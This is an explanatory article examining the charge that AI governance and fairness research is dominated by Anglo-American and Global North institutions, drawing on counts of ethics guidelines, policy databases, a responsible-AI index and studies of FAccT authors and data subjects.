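# Anglo-American and Global North dominance in AI governance research

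## What the charge says, and where AI governance research is done

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and norms that governments, companies and international bodies use, or should use, to control artificial intelligence. It has been an organised field for about ten years, and most of its best-known centres are in England, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics argue that people in a few rich, English-speaking cities write about the whole world and wrongly assume that everyone shares their institutions and fears.

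The complaint is almost as old as the field. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of social-science work on five world regions, described analyses of AI's global effects as biased towards American perspectives and short of research from elsewhere. In a discussion paper from an Indian research institute, Anupama Vijayakumar argues that because organisations from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) dominate the debate on AI ethics, the resulting ethics reflects Northern values and worries, and the concerns of the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries) hardly appear.

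### Three claims

The charge combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The claim about composition is that the researchers work in few places. The claim about assumptions is that their work treats Western institutions and Western threats as the normal case. The claim about effects is that the institutions they propose are worse as a result, for instance because they leave states out or overlook harms that fall mostly outside the West.

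Where AI governance work is done, what assumptions it rests on and what effects it has can vary independently. A researcher in London can spend her career on data workers in Nairobi, so her location is weak evidence of her assumptions. A parliament in the Global South can write Western assumptions into its own law by copying European law almost clause by clause. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes pressure of this sort as the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules to countries that had no hand in writing them. A proposed treaty body might exclude most states because its designers never thought about them, or because the great powers would refuse to join a larger one. The make-up of the research field is relevant only in the first case.

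The claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. Author counts can show much about who does the research, but not whether a fairness test built in California works in India. Neither counts nor tests can show what happened to a proposal once it reached diplomats.

### How the centres arose

The Oxford line begins with the Future of Humanity Institute, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set up in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including human extinction. Allan Dafoe, who taught international politics at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside the institute in 2018. By its own account, GovAI's forerunners were a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale (2016) and a Governance of AI Program at Oxford (2017). GovAI studies how companies should develop general-purpose AI, how states should regulate it and how they might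 coordinate, and focuses on threats to security.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. GovAI explained at the time that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and that the university would not let him hold both jobs. According to the 404 Media article *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the parent institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

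In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the motive plainly: closeness to the people it wants to influence, and a role as "a central node" of the field. In October 2025 it ran its first fellowship in Washington, and for 2026 it plans a larger presence there. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and had spent $11.9 million over the year, nearly double the 2024 figure. (Its staff also call 2025 their "first full year as an independent organization", apparently with its finances in mind, since the break with Oxford came four years earlier.)

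Oxford still has its own centre, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which combines technical and policy work under Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. In 2026 its researchers warned British members of parliament that the country could not count on access to the most advanced AI, and the initiative held a meeting in New Delhi ahead of India's AI summit.

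The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2012 and works on dangers that could end in extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with a wider brief covering the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Both now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the existential risk centre has a new director in 2026, S.M. Amadae. According to a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust paid for the Leverhulme Centre. Its partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley were also in Britain and the United States, the two countries at the centre of the critics' complaint.

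London's influence has grown since the British government announced an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a state body for testing advanced models, at its Bletchley summit in November 2023. The city also has the Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society.

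The largest centre in Washington is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019 as part of Georgetown University. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its interim director, Helen Toner, recalls it as the city's first think tank entirely on security and emerging technology, and says it quickly became the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy, which is her own ranking. Its staff read Chinese sources closely. For one 2025 study, they went through nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to see how China's army buys from commercial firms. They are clearly informed about the world outside the West, though they study what China's choices mean for American security.

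Other Washington groups have a similar focus or a broader one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports in its *2025 Year in Review* that its research on verifying the location of chips contributed to a bill in Congress. The Carnegie Endowment's technology programme covers cyber threats and biotechnology as well as AI, and its aims include global digital inclusion. Carnegie also published an essay that opens with the question of how worries about AI differ between the Global South and the Global North (Singh, 2024).

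The Bay Area has both leading AI companies and research groups. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies write their own safety frameworks, documents that set thresholds beyond which a model would pose unacceptable risk. GovAI's researchers advise companies on drafting these frameworks. Nearby non-profits include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 and now in Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022 and based in San Francisco. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in 2019.

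People often move between these places, which seem to form a single labour market with few entry points. GovAI lists former fellows and staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, CSET and the AI Security Institute, and says that about 60% of its fellowship alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for fewer than a hundred positions, and the successful applicants spent three months in London or Washington.

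Still, a list of famous centres cannot establish the claim about the field's composition, because the centres an English-speaking reader has heard of are the ones with English-language press and large donors. Groups such as Research ICT Africa and Digital Asia Hub have worked on the same questions for years but have received far less attention.

### North, South and Majority

The American activist Carl Oglesby first used the term "global south" in 1969, in an essay against the Vietnam War. In the 1980s the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line on the map between rich and poor countries based on income per head, and the term caught on as a politer substitute for "Third World". The Global South traditionally includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The Global North is the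 rest of the world. Some scholars instead use the terms to describe relations of power, so that poor migrants in the United States belong to the "South" and a ruling elite in India does not.

The term "Global Majority" emphasises population size. Okolo and Raji use it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been socially and economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities.

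Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) make the most careful case in this field against the term "Global South". Their November brief for Stanford HAI, *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, draws on interviews with 20 scholars and practitioners. They object that the term lumps together countries with very different politics and technology, and that it casts them as markets for products from elsewhere. They also found that people use it as shorthand for being behind, with European data protection law as the standard for catching up, and that it hints at technological illiteracy in places whose minerals, labour and knowledge go into Western AI.

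Their interviewees often use the phrase "Global South" anyway. One Ethiopian researcher based in Europe said that Westerners are more likely to notice his work if he uses it. Others found it useful for getting funding or building alliances. Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that "Majority World" would do better, since a new label can pick up the old stereotypes, and they advise naming the specific region or community. They also want funding that does not depend on the United States and Europe, because, they argue, American and European money keeps the vocabulary in use.

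In the longer study behind the brief, *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) report that they approached 60 people, found partly through their own networks, and could interview only English speakers. The interviews are enough to show that the pressure to use the term exists, because the interviewees were describing their own conduct, but they don't measure how common the stereotypes are among people who read the term.

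Lumping different countries together as the Global South is the biggest problem for anyone testing the charge, and China is the worst case. China falls in the South on the traditional definition, yet it has leading AI companies and exports its technology. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, points out that China's standing in industry and standards-setting blurs the division between North and South. A South African interviewee in the Stanford study said of China that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". If a count puts China in the South, the Southern share can rise every year while Africa's stays at zero. Jilani, in *The Trap of Catchalls*, an opinion piece in an art magazine, similarly objects to a category that groups Qatar and Singapore with Lesotho and Yemen.

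The same thing happens on a smaller scale with India. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) acknowledges that much research on "Global South" contexts is really about India and its neighbours. A figure for the Global South therefore means little without a list of the countries it includes.

### Where authors work and where they come from

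Most counts rely on affiliation, the institution that an author names on a paper. Affiliation records where an author works, and some of the charge's best-known advocates work in the places they criticise. Marie-Therese Png wrote her critique of Northern-led AI governance at the Oxford Internet Institute. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), she recounts an internship at DeepMind, where she tried to base the alignment of AI with human values on Buddhist, Confucian, Indigenous and Ubuntu thought. She also describes working at the United Nations on behalf of "Global South" stakeholders. Chinasa Okolo's institute, Technecultura, is in Washington, and her co-author Mubarak Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate in Illinois. A count by affiliation places Png in Britain and Okolo and Raji in the United States. A 2025 paper on how AI ethics sidelines Southern voices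 had a lead author at Cambridge, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025).

The Stanford interviews give a rough idea of how much a count by affiliation can differ from a count by origin. Ten of the 20 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, Canada, Germany or Ireland, so half the group was Northern by affiliation. Yet all 18 who stated an ethnicity or origin named one that was at least partly African, Latin American or South Asian. Radiya-Dixit and Christin sought people who engage with global politics, so their sample is not a reliable guide to proportions in the field as a whole.

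Which measure is better depends on the claim. Affiliation is better for showing where the jobs, grants and seminars are, since counting by origin could make a field look global even if every salary came from London. Neither measure shows what assumptions the research makes, which can only be found by reading it. An author from Lagos who works in Washington may bring knowledge that her colleagues lack, but she may also learn to write for Washington readers, as the Ethiopian researcher in Europe evidently has.

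### The simplest rival explanation

An ordinary explanation for this concentration is that research gathers where the laboratories, governments and universities already are. This can happen without anyone thinking that Africa does not matter. GovAI moved to be near its audience, CSET is based near Congress and the Pentagon, and people who study the most capable models want to talk to the people who build them. The critics Okolo and Raji describe much the same mechanism in AI research, where rich companies attract talent with higher salaries, and the talent attracts more money.

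A similar argument exists about diplomacy. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for GovAI's blog before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan explains why officials in rich countries prefer to talk among themselves: small groups agree faster, most of the risk comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, and rules that start in a small club can spread later. Adan thinks these reasons have merit but that officials underrate the case for inclusion. Part of that case is that AI capabilities spread and a regime will eventually need the states it left out.

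Concentration alone does not prove that the research is wrong, either. A GovAI report by Luca Righetti estimates that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks with them, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Whether that estimate is sound does not depend on where GovAI is based. Location is more likely to affect which estimates researchers choose to make. GovAI's research plans for 2026 focus mostly on risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, the economic effects of AI and United States policy, and no other country's policy has its own heading.

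Nearness to leading laboratories also leaves some of the pattern unexplained. Conferences usually meet in the Global North and often require authors to attend, and *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* notes that visas and travel costs keep Southern scholars away. Living near a laboratory has no bearing on that barrier. AI also depends on data labelling, mining and product trials as well as on model training, and much of that work happens in the Global South. If researchers simply went where their subject was, Nairobi should have a large, well-funded centre for the study of data labour. And if leading laboratories attract governance research, Beijing should have a great deal of it.

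## Who wrote the AI ethics guidelines and policies

Much of the numerical evidence for the claim about composition comes from counting documents. From about 2016, companies, ministries, universities and charities published scores of AI ethics guidelines, which set out principles that people who build or use AI should follow. Researchers can sort these guidelines by country fairly easily because they are public and most carry the name of an organisation with a known address.

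### The survey of 2019

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), at ETH Zurich, assembled 84 AI ethics documents to find out whether the world was converging on one set of ethical principles. The geographic breakdown was a secondary result. In the June 2019 preprint, the United States accounts for 20 documents and the United Kingdom for 14, together 40% of the total. The European Union has 19, six from its own institutions and 13 from member states. Japan has four, and India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have one each. African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies, and no Chinese organisation is listed as an issuer.

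Jobin and colleagues wrote that richer countries had more say in the AI ethics debate than poorer ones, and they worried that local knowledge, cultural variety and fairness between regions would suffer. They also warned that efforts to harmonise AI ethics across borders could wipe out real moral differences.

The warning is reasonable, but it is based on which regions were missing from the survey. Transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appear in more than half of the 84 documents, while sustainability appears in 14 and solidarity in only six. The survey had no African or Latin American documents to compare, so it can't show whether authors from those regions would have put solidarity higher.

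### What the search could find

Nobody kept a complete catalogue of AI guidelines in 2019, so the search method mattered a great deal. Jobin and colleagues first found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to guidelines. They then searched Google for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They followed every link in the first 30 results for each phrase and checked the rest up to the 200th, which added 28 documents. They found another 17 through the reference lists of those documents, and the last 12 by monitoring new releases until 23 April 2019.

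A document also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. A Brazilian guideline in Portuguese or a Chinese one in Chinese could qualify only in translation. One of the four Japanese entries is an unofficial translation. Following references probably skewed the collection further toward English, since English documents tend to cite other English documents. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that a language bias may have affected their collection.

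At least one Chinese document was available, a white paper on AI standardisation that came out in a 2018 version. Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center included it in a collection of only 36 documents. China's absence from the 2019 survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese bodies were not writing on AI ethics.

How the survey sorted and counted documents also affected the Anglo-American share. It classes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, as "international", although every organisation behind it was British or American, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. That label makes the share look slightly smaller than it was. Counting multiple documents from the same organisation makes it look larger. Nine of the 20 American documents came from four issuers: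 the AI Now Institute, a research group that published three yearly reports, and the companies Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

### A larger count from Brazil

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries. The team, based mostly at a Catholic university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, started from two existing catalogues, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more documents, accepting texts in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish.

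The geography hardly changed at the top. The United States had 58 documents and the United Kingdom 24, or 41% together, almost exactly the share of 2019. Further down there was some movement: China went from none to 11 and Latin America from none to seven. All of Africa had a single document, and so did India. (Corrêa and colleagues describe Europe and North America together as a third of their sample, but their own figures, 63 documents from Western Europe and 69 from North America, come to two thirds.)

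This suggests that the 2019 survey did not miss many Latin American guidelines by excluding documents in Spanish and Portuguese. If it had, a Brazilian team that read both languages should have found more than seven from the region, and more than three from Brazil. The result is not evidence about guidelines in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. It also adds little about later years, since nearly two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, the same burst of publishing that Jobin and colleagues had surveyed.

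Corrêa and colleagues doubted their own findings about where guidelines come from. They note that China published about 102,000 papers on AI in 2019 and the United States about 74,000, yet China accounted for under 6% of the guidelines they collected. They attribute this to their limited range of languages, the lack of representative databases and their own unfamiliarity with where to look. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country's output of AI papers, many of them technical, is a poor predictor of how many ethics statements its companies will issue.

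Counts of AI guidelines leave out other kinds of governance. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy, and Mauritius had announced a national AI council, but none of that counts as an "AI guideline". Guidelines suit organisations that want to state principles without taking on legal duties, and 98% of the 200 documents had no legal force. In North America, companies wrote about a third of the documents and government bodies wrote a sixth. A region with few large technology companies will have few such documents, even if its lawyers and officials think a lot about AI.

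Specialised collections are similarly skewed. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* found eight guidelines for AI in healthcare that met its criteria. Two came from intergovernmental organisations and six from high-income countries, though these included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Counting government policy

*Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, covers much more than guidelines. Its database holds 734 "policy instruments", including laws, national strategies, voluntary principles and 283 government programmes.

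| | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues | Igarapé Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 200 | 734 |
| United States | 20 | 58 | 131 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| US and UK share | 40% | 41% | 25% |
| China | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 | 45 (with the Caribbean) |
| Africa | 0 | 1 | 15 (sub-Saharan only) |

The Anglo-American share falls to a quarter. The wider definition must explain part of the drop, since any state can adopt an AI strategy but few are home to a company like IBM. Real change over time explains another part. The Global South produced 20% of new entries in 2017 and 38% in 2024, according to Igarapé. Sub-Saharan Africa produced three instruments in 2015–2019 and 12 in the next five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that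 had no formal AI policy five years ago.

Igarapé follows a United Nations classification that matches the traditional definition of the Global South, so it counts China and Singapore as Southern. Those two countries and India supply 76 of the 183 Southern entries. India also accounts for 25 of the 26 entries from South Asia, where Igarapé reports that output nearly tripled. Growth in the Global South is thus to a large extent growth in three countries whose governments have had money and ambition for AI for years.

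Despite its size, the database is also not fully independent of the earlier counts. Igarapé's researchers took many entries from the AI policy observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They added guidelines from AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which Corrêa and colleagues had also used, and from the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Any regional gaps in those lists carried over to the database. Igarapé's team tried to correct for them with its own searches, which found 19% of the Southern entries and 11% of the Northern ones.

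Private companies issued 13% of the Northern instruments in the database but only 3% of the Southern ones, while governments issued 92% of the Southern ones. Igarapé suggests that this may mean Southern policymaking excludes some voices, but the database's mix of sources probably explains part of the contrast. The OECD list, which supplied 58% of the Southern entries, leaves out companies and civil society. The AlgorithmWatch inventory and the Jobin survey, which include companies, contributed far more to the Northern side. An Indian company's statement of principles could therefore enter the database through fewer sources than an American company's. Igarapé's researchers acknowledge the possible bias but think the contrast would remain without it. They may well be right about its direction, if not its size.

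Such counts also give every document the same weight. Igarapé found only three comprehensive AI laws in force in January 2025, in the European Union, China and Peru. The United States had no such law, even though it had the most entries of any country.

### An index run from Africa

The Global Index on Responsible AI avoids several of these problems. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on the same list of topics, so the index did not rely on English-language Google searches to find Kenyan or Vietnamese policies. The topics fall under five headings: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and safety. The experts looked for laws and policies, signs that governments were carrying them out, and activity by civil society groups.

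The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025. According to the centre's announcement of the results, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, some national framework covered 4.7 topics in the average Southern country, up from 2.5 in the first edition. The Northern average rose from 8.2 to 11.1.

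In absolute terms, the South fell slightly further behind the North, as the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The centre reports these changes as percentages, 88% growth in the South against 35% in the North, which makes the South appear to be catching up. Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends on whether early growth in the South continues once countries have covered the easy topics.

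Southern frameworks are also weaker in law, with 78% of cases non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. The experts found evidence that governments were implementing active frameworks in 45% of Southern cases, compared with 55% across all countries. Because local experts gathered this evidence, poor searching is a much less likely explanation for the gap than it was in 2019. Many Southern governments have written fewer rules on these topics, and fewer enforceable ones.

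The index's ranking of countries also differs sharply from the document counts. Brazil has five instruments in Igarapé's database and scores 63 out of 100, while the United States has 131 and scores 53. Nigeria ranks above China, and Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* places Nigeria 38th in the world and first in Africa. The index rewards rules that protect human rights, so a country gains little from having many strategies for building up its AI industry.

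The centre built its indicators from global commitments such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the OECD's principles. Nearly every state belongs to UNESCO, but many do not belong to the OECD. A government that has regulated something outside those texts gets no credit for it, so a low score may partly reflect different priorities. The funding also came largely from the North. The British and Canadian governments supported the second edition, and IDRC, Canada's agency for development research, lists itself, the Canadian foreign ministry and the United States' aid agency among the funders of the first. This does not show that the funders shaped the findings, but even an index run from South Africa depends on the kind of funding that Radiya-Dixit and Christin found keeps Northern vocabulary in use.

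### From documents to research

Counts of guidelines show fairly well which organisations were publicly proposing rules for AI, but reveal little about who was studying it. Academic and research institutions issued only nine of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey. The British list includes the local branches of the consultancies PwC and Accenture, and Sage, which sells accounting software. Of the Oxford, Cambridge, London and Washington research centres behind the charge of dominance, only the two that produced the *Malicious Use* report appear. Corrêa and colleagues excluded academic papers.

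A country can produce AI governance research even if it has no guidelines on the map. A grant from the Chinese University of Hong Kong supported *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a report with chapters on India and China that came out in the same month as the Jobin preprint. Jobin and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of AI principles by Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, although their own list has no Chinese guideline. Lu and Huangfu later worked on a Beijing index of AI governance, described in *AGILE Index 2025* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In India, the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) is its second yearly review of how countries and companies govern AI. A count of guidelines would miss work like this because the work analyses rules rather than issuing them.

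The counts can also mislead about influence. Citations are a better measure because they show whether people use a document. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined citations in Chinese academic papers on AI ethics. Of the 110 papers in its sample that discussed an existing guideline, more than half referred to European texts, chiefly the EU's data protection law and its guidelines for trustworthy AI, while 26% referred to Chinese government guidelines. More papers (37) mentioned the Three Laws of Robotics, by the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, than the Chinese government's best-known principles (21).

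These papers partly support the critics' case, since scholars in a country with its own rules argued largely in terms that others had set. But American guidelines came up much less often than European ones, although the United States had issued more documents than any other country. Brussels seems to have supplied more of the vocabulary than Washington or Oxford, even though it has few of the famous research centres. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise name regulation spilling across borders as one of the pressures on Southern states.

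## Authors and people studied at the FAccT conference and in fairness research

Some of the most detailed counts of research papers cover fairness research, the study of whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others and how to prevent it. The field's leading meeting is the annual ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018.

Fairness researchers often study data about people in other countries. A researcher in Paris, for example, can test a lending algorithm on American census records. That paper would count toward France in a tally of authors and toward the United States in a tally of people studied.

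### The people in the data

In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge made the first full count of the people studied in FAccT papers. They used a method that other researchers had already applied to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, and the term comes from psychology, where Joseph Henrich and two colleagues found in 2010 that 96% of research samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population.

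A review of FAccT's first five years, 2018 to 2022, covered all 416 papers. Only 226 used any dataset, and the reviewers excluded 98 of those because the data were not about people or because the number or country of the people was unclear. That left 128 papers, 31% of the total. In 84% of these, every participant came from a Western country, and in 63% every participant came from the United States. Nine papers had only non-Western participants and 11 had a mixture. The review counts Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina as non-Western, so the non-Western papers are not all about poor countries.

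To compare countries of different sizes, Septiandri and colleagues calculated a "papers ratio":

papers ratio = (country's share of papers) ÷ (country's share of world population)

American participants appear in 106 of the 128 papers. A paper with participants from several countries counts once for each country, which gives 228 entries, 46.5% of them American. The United States has about 4.3% of the world's people, so its share of the entries is roughly 10.8 times its share of the population. India appears in eight papers, or 3.5% of the entries, and has nearly 18% of the world's people, which gives a ratio of 0.2. Relative to population, Americans appear more than 50 times as often as Indians.

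The ratio is unreliable for small countries. A single paper with Icelandic participants gives Iceland a ratio of 94. Population is also only one possible benchmark. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), a study of researchers in language technology, mentions that scholars have also proposed an even balance between regions or a distribution that follows the number of universities in each.

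Much of the American lead comes from a few old datasets. Seventy per cent of the 128 papers used only ready-made data. The Adult dataset, which comes from an American national survey, appears in 23 papers, and 21 used records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Germany ranks second, with 20 papers, but 13 of the 128 papers used one dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. Researchers chose that dataset because it was a free and familiar standard test for a method, so those 13 papers can hardly be called studies of German society.

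Septiandri and colleagues say in their abstract that only researchers who collected their own data from local people added diversity. In their statistical test, however, papers with newly collected data were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 35 such papers.

They also examined whether authors' locations affected which people they studied. The 128 papers had authors in 20 countries and participants from 50, so FAccT researchers studied people in many countries that had no authors in the sample. Papers with authors from several countries were not significantly less WEIRD in statistical terms, though there were only 32 of them. In the much larger CHI sample, papers with authors from more countries relied somewhat less on rich and highly educated populations. The earlier CHI study also found that 81% of papers used participants from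 the country where the authors worked. Having authors from more countries would therefore probably broaden the range of participants, at least where researchers recruit people themselves, but it would have less effect where researchers all use the same downloaded data.

### The authors

For *Whose fairness?*, published in July 2026, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, counted the authors on 692 papers on bias in AI. All but one of the papers date from 2015 or later. The team found them by searching five large databases and the FAccT proceedings and by following citations, then sorted them by hand into five areas. The largest is general fairness (319 papers), which covers definitions and methods not tied to any one use. The others are language models (151), health (115), recommender systems (69) and methods for network data (38).

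| Country | Papers with any author there | First-authored papers | Share of all first-authored papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 48.7% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 6.8% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 5.6% |
| India | 25 | 20 | 2.9% |

(Shrestha and colleagues also give the British total as 70 in one passage. The ranking of first authors does not depend on it.)

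Britain's share is small, although critics name it alongside the United States. "American" therefore describes the dominance in this field better than "Anglo-American".

Shrestha and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one first-authored paper. The coefficient would be 0 if every country had led the same number of papers and close to 1 if one country had led them all. The countries averaged about 13 papers each, so a coefficient of 0.78 means that two countries picked at random differ by about 21 papers on average.

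The coefficient of 0.78 may understate or overstate the problem, depending on what one considers a fair distribution. It leaves out countries with no papers, and adding the roughly 140 other members of the United Nations as zeros would raise it to about 0.94. But it also gives India and Iceland equal weight, so it would be well above zero even if every country published in proportion to its population.

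Leadership is much less concentrated among institutions. The coefficient for first authors is 0.39 across 369 institutions, partly because most of them led only one or two papers. Google is a prominent collaborator in general fairness, but Carnegie Mellon and Cornell lead more papers. The American lead in this field comes from a large number of universities, rather than from the control by a few famous centres that critics describe in AI governance.

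The American lead is greatest in general fairness, where 58.3% of the papers had a first author in the United States, compared with about 40% in the other four areas combined. Chinese institutions led about 17% of the papers on language models and on recommender systems, but only 1.3% of those on general fairness (about four of 319).

Co-authorship follows a similar pattern. Researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom write together most often, with 29 joint papers, followed by those in the United States and Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). Researchers in Germany also often write with colleagues in the United Kingdom, Italy and France. Global South countries other than China hardly appear in the network, and Shrestha and colleagues single out India as surprisingly marginal given its many universities and engineers.

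They interpret the network as a case of the "Matthew effect", in which already prominent researchers attract more partners and recognition. It may well be one, but confirming that would require following the network over time, not just looking at a single snapshot. The United States has authors on 56% of all the papers, so it would be everyone's most frequent partner even if researchers chose co-authors at random.

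### Does concentration in general fairness spread?

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the concentration of American authors in general fairness research also affects applied work. In their account, researchers in health or language technology take their definitions, benchmarks and methods from the general research, along with the assumptions American authors have built into it.

The concentration in general fairness and the higher citation counts of its papers are both measurements. Its papers have a median of 13 citations, more than those in most other areas and above the median of nine for the whole collection. The spreading is an inference, and part of the evidence for it is weak. Shrestha and colleagues used software to group the 692 abstracts by similarity of language, and they stress that general fairness papers appeared in all four groups. But 81% of those papers were in one group,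 and the share rose to 90% when the team used the software's standard settings, which does not look like a subject that runs through all the others.

Similar vocabulary would not prove borrowing. A direct test would record which fairness definitions the health papers use and who first proposed them. The citation totals that Shrestha and colleagues report for each area do not include this information.

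The inference is still plausible because fairness researchers reuse one another's tools. Of 128 FAccT papers, 21 relied on the same American court data, and researchers could easily share definitions too. Shrestha and colleagues concede that their data do not establish that those definitions fail in other countries. Studies in India and Latin America have tested that question directly.

Papers from Canada, Austria, Spain and Britain had higher median citations than American ones. Among the 11 countries with enough papers to compare, the number of papers was not significantly related to median citations, though 11 countries is a very small sample. Citations in this field are also very uneven, so country totals hide large differences between papers. The median paper has nine citations, and the most cited, a study of racial bias in an American health algorithm, has 5,913.

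### Signs of change

Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers in computer science and law, more than twice as many as Shrestha and colleagues, and sorted them by the country of the first author's institution. Most papers came from the Global North in every year, but the Global South's share was rising.

Lenders and Oloo report "an almost 20% uptick in contributions from the Global South institutions in 2023", compared with about 5% in earlier years, but it is unclear how much the Southern share rose. It could have reached almost 20%, risen by almost 20 percentage points to about 25%, or grown by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. The first reading is the most likely, since a move from 5% to 6% would hardly count as the "noteworthy shift" they describe, but any quotation of the figure should mention the ambiguity.

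Lenders and Oloo count all of Asia except Japan and Israel as part of the Global South, so much of the Southern growth could come from China, as in the Igarapé Institute's database. China and India together led 10% of the papers in Shrestha's collection, and China led more than two thirds of those. Lenders and Oloo single out Africa as especially poorly represented.

They also recorded which places the papers were about, judging by titles and abstracts. The United States came up 82 times, Europe 60, China nine, India seven and Africa three. Even if no paper named more than one place, only 224 of the 1,570 named any, so at least 86% presented their subject without saying where it applied. A paper that tests a general method on COMPAS data would usually be among them. This is some of the better evidence for the critics' claim about assumptions, because it suggests that most authors regard fairness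 as a problem that looks much the same everywhere. (A mathematical paper may have good reason to think so.)

Other counts have found the same concentration. The Cambridge-led paper on the sidelining of Southern voices, which Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2025, covered nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications. According to Gates Cambridge, 44 of the top 50 institutions were in Europe or North America, four were in Australia and two were in Asia. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa had none. A top-50 list can miss regions where research is spread over many small groups, but no plausible number of such groups would close this gap. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found that software fairness research was largely concentrated in the Global North, and described the exact reasons as difficult to pinpoint.

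One reason is that AI research as a whole is geographically concentrated. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, cite a ranking of countries by their papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2020. The top ten included no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, and the separate lists of the top 100 universities and top 100 companies had no African or Latin American entries. Fairness research may be slightly more geographically diverse than AI research as a whole. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* reports that a quarter of leading language technology researchers worked on fairness topics, compared with all of those in Oceania and one of the two in Africa. This is weak evidence at most, because the data included only two researchers in Africa.

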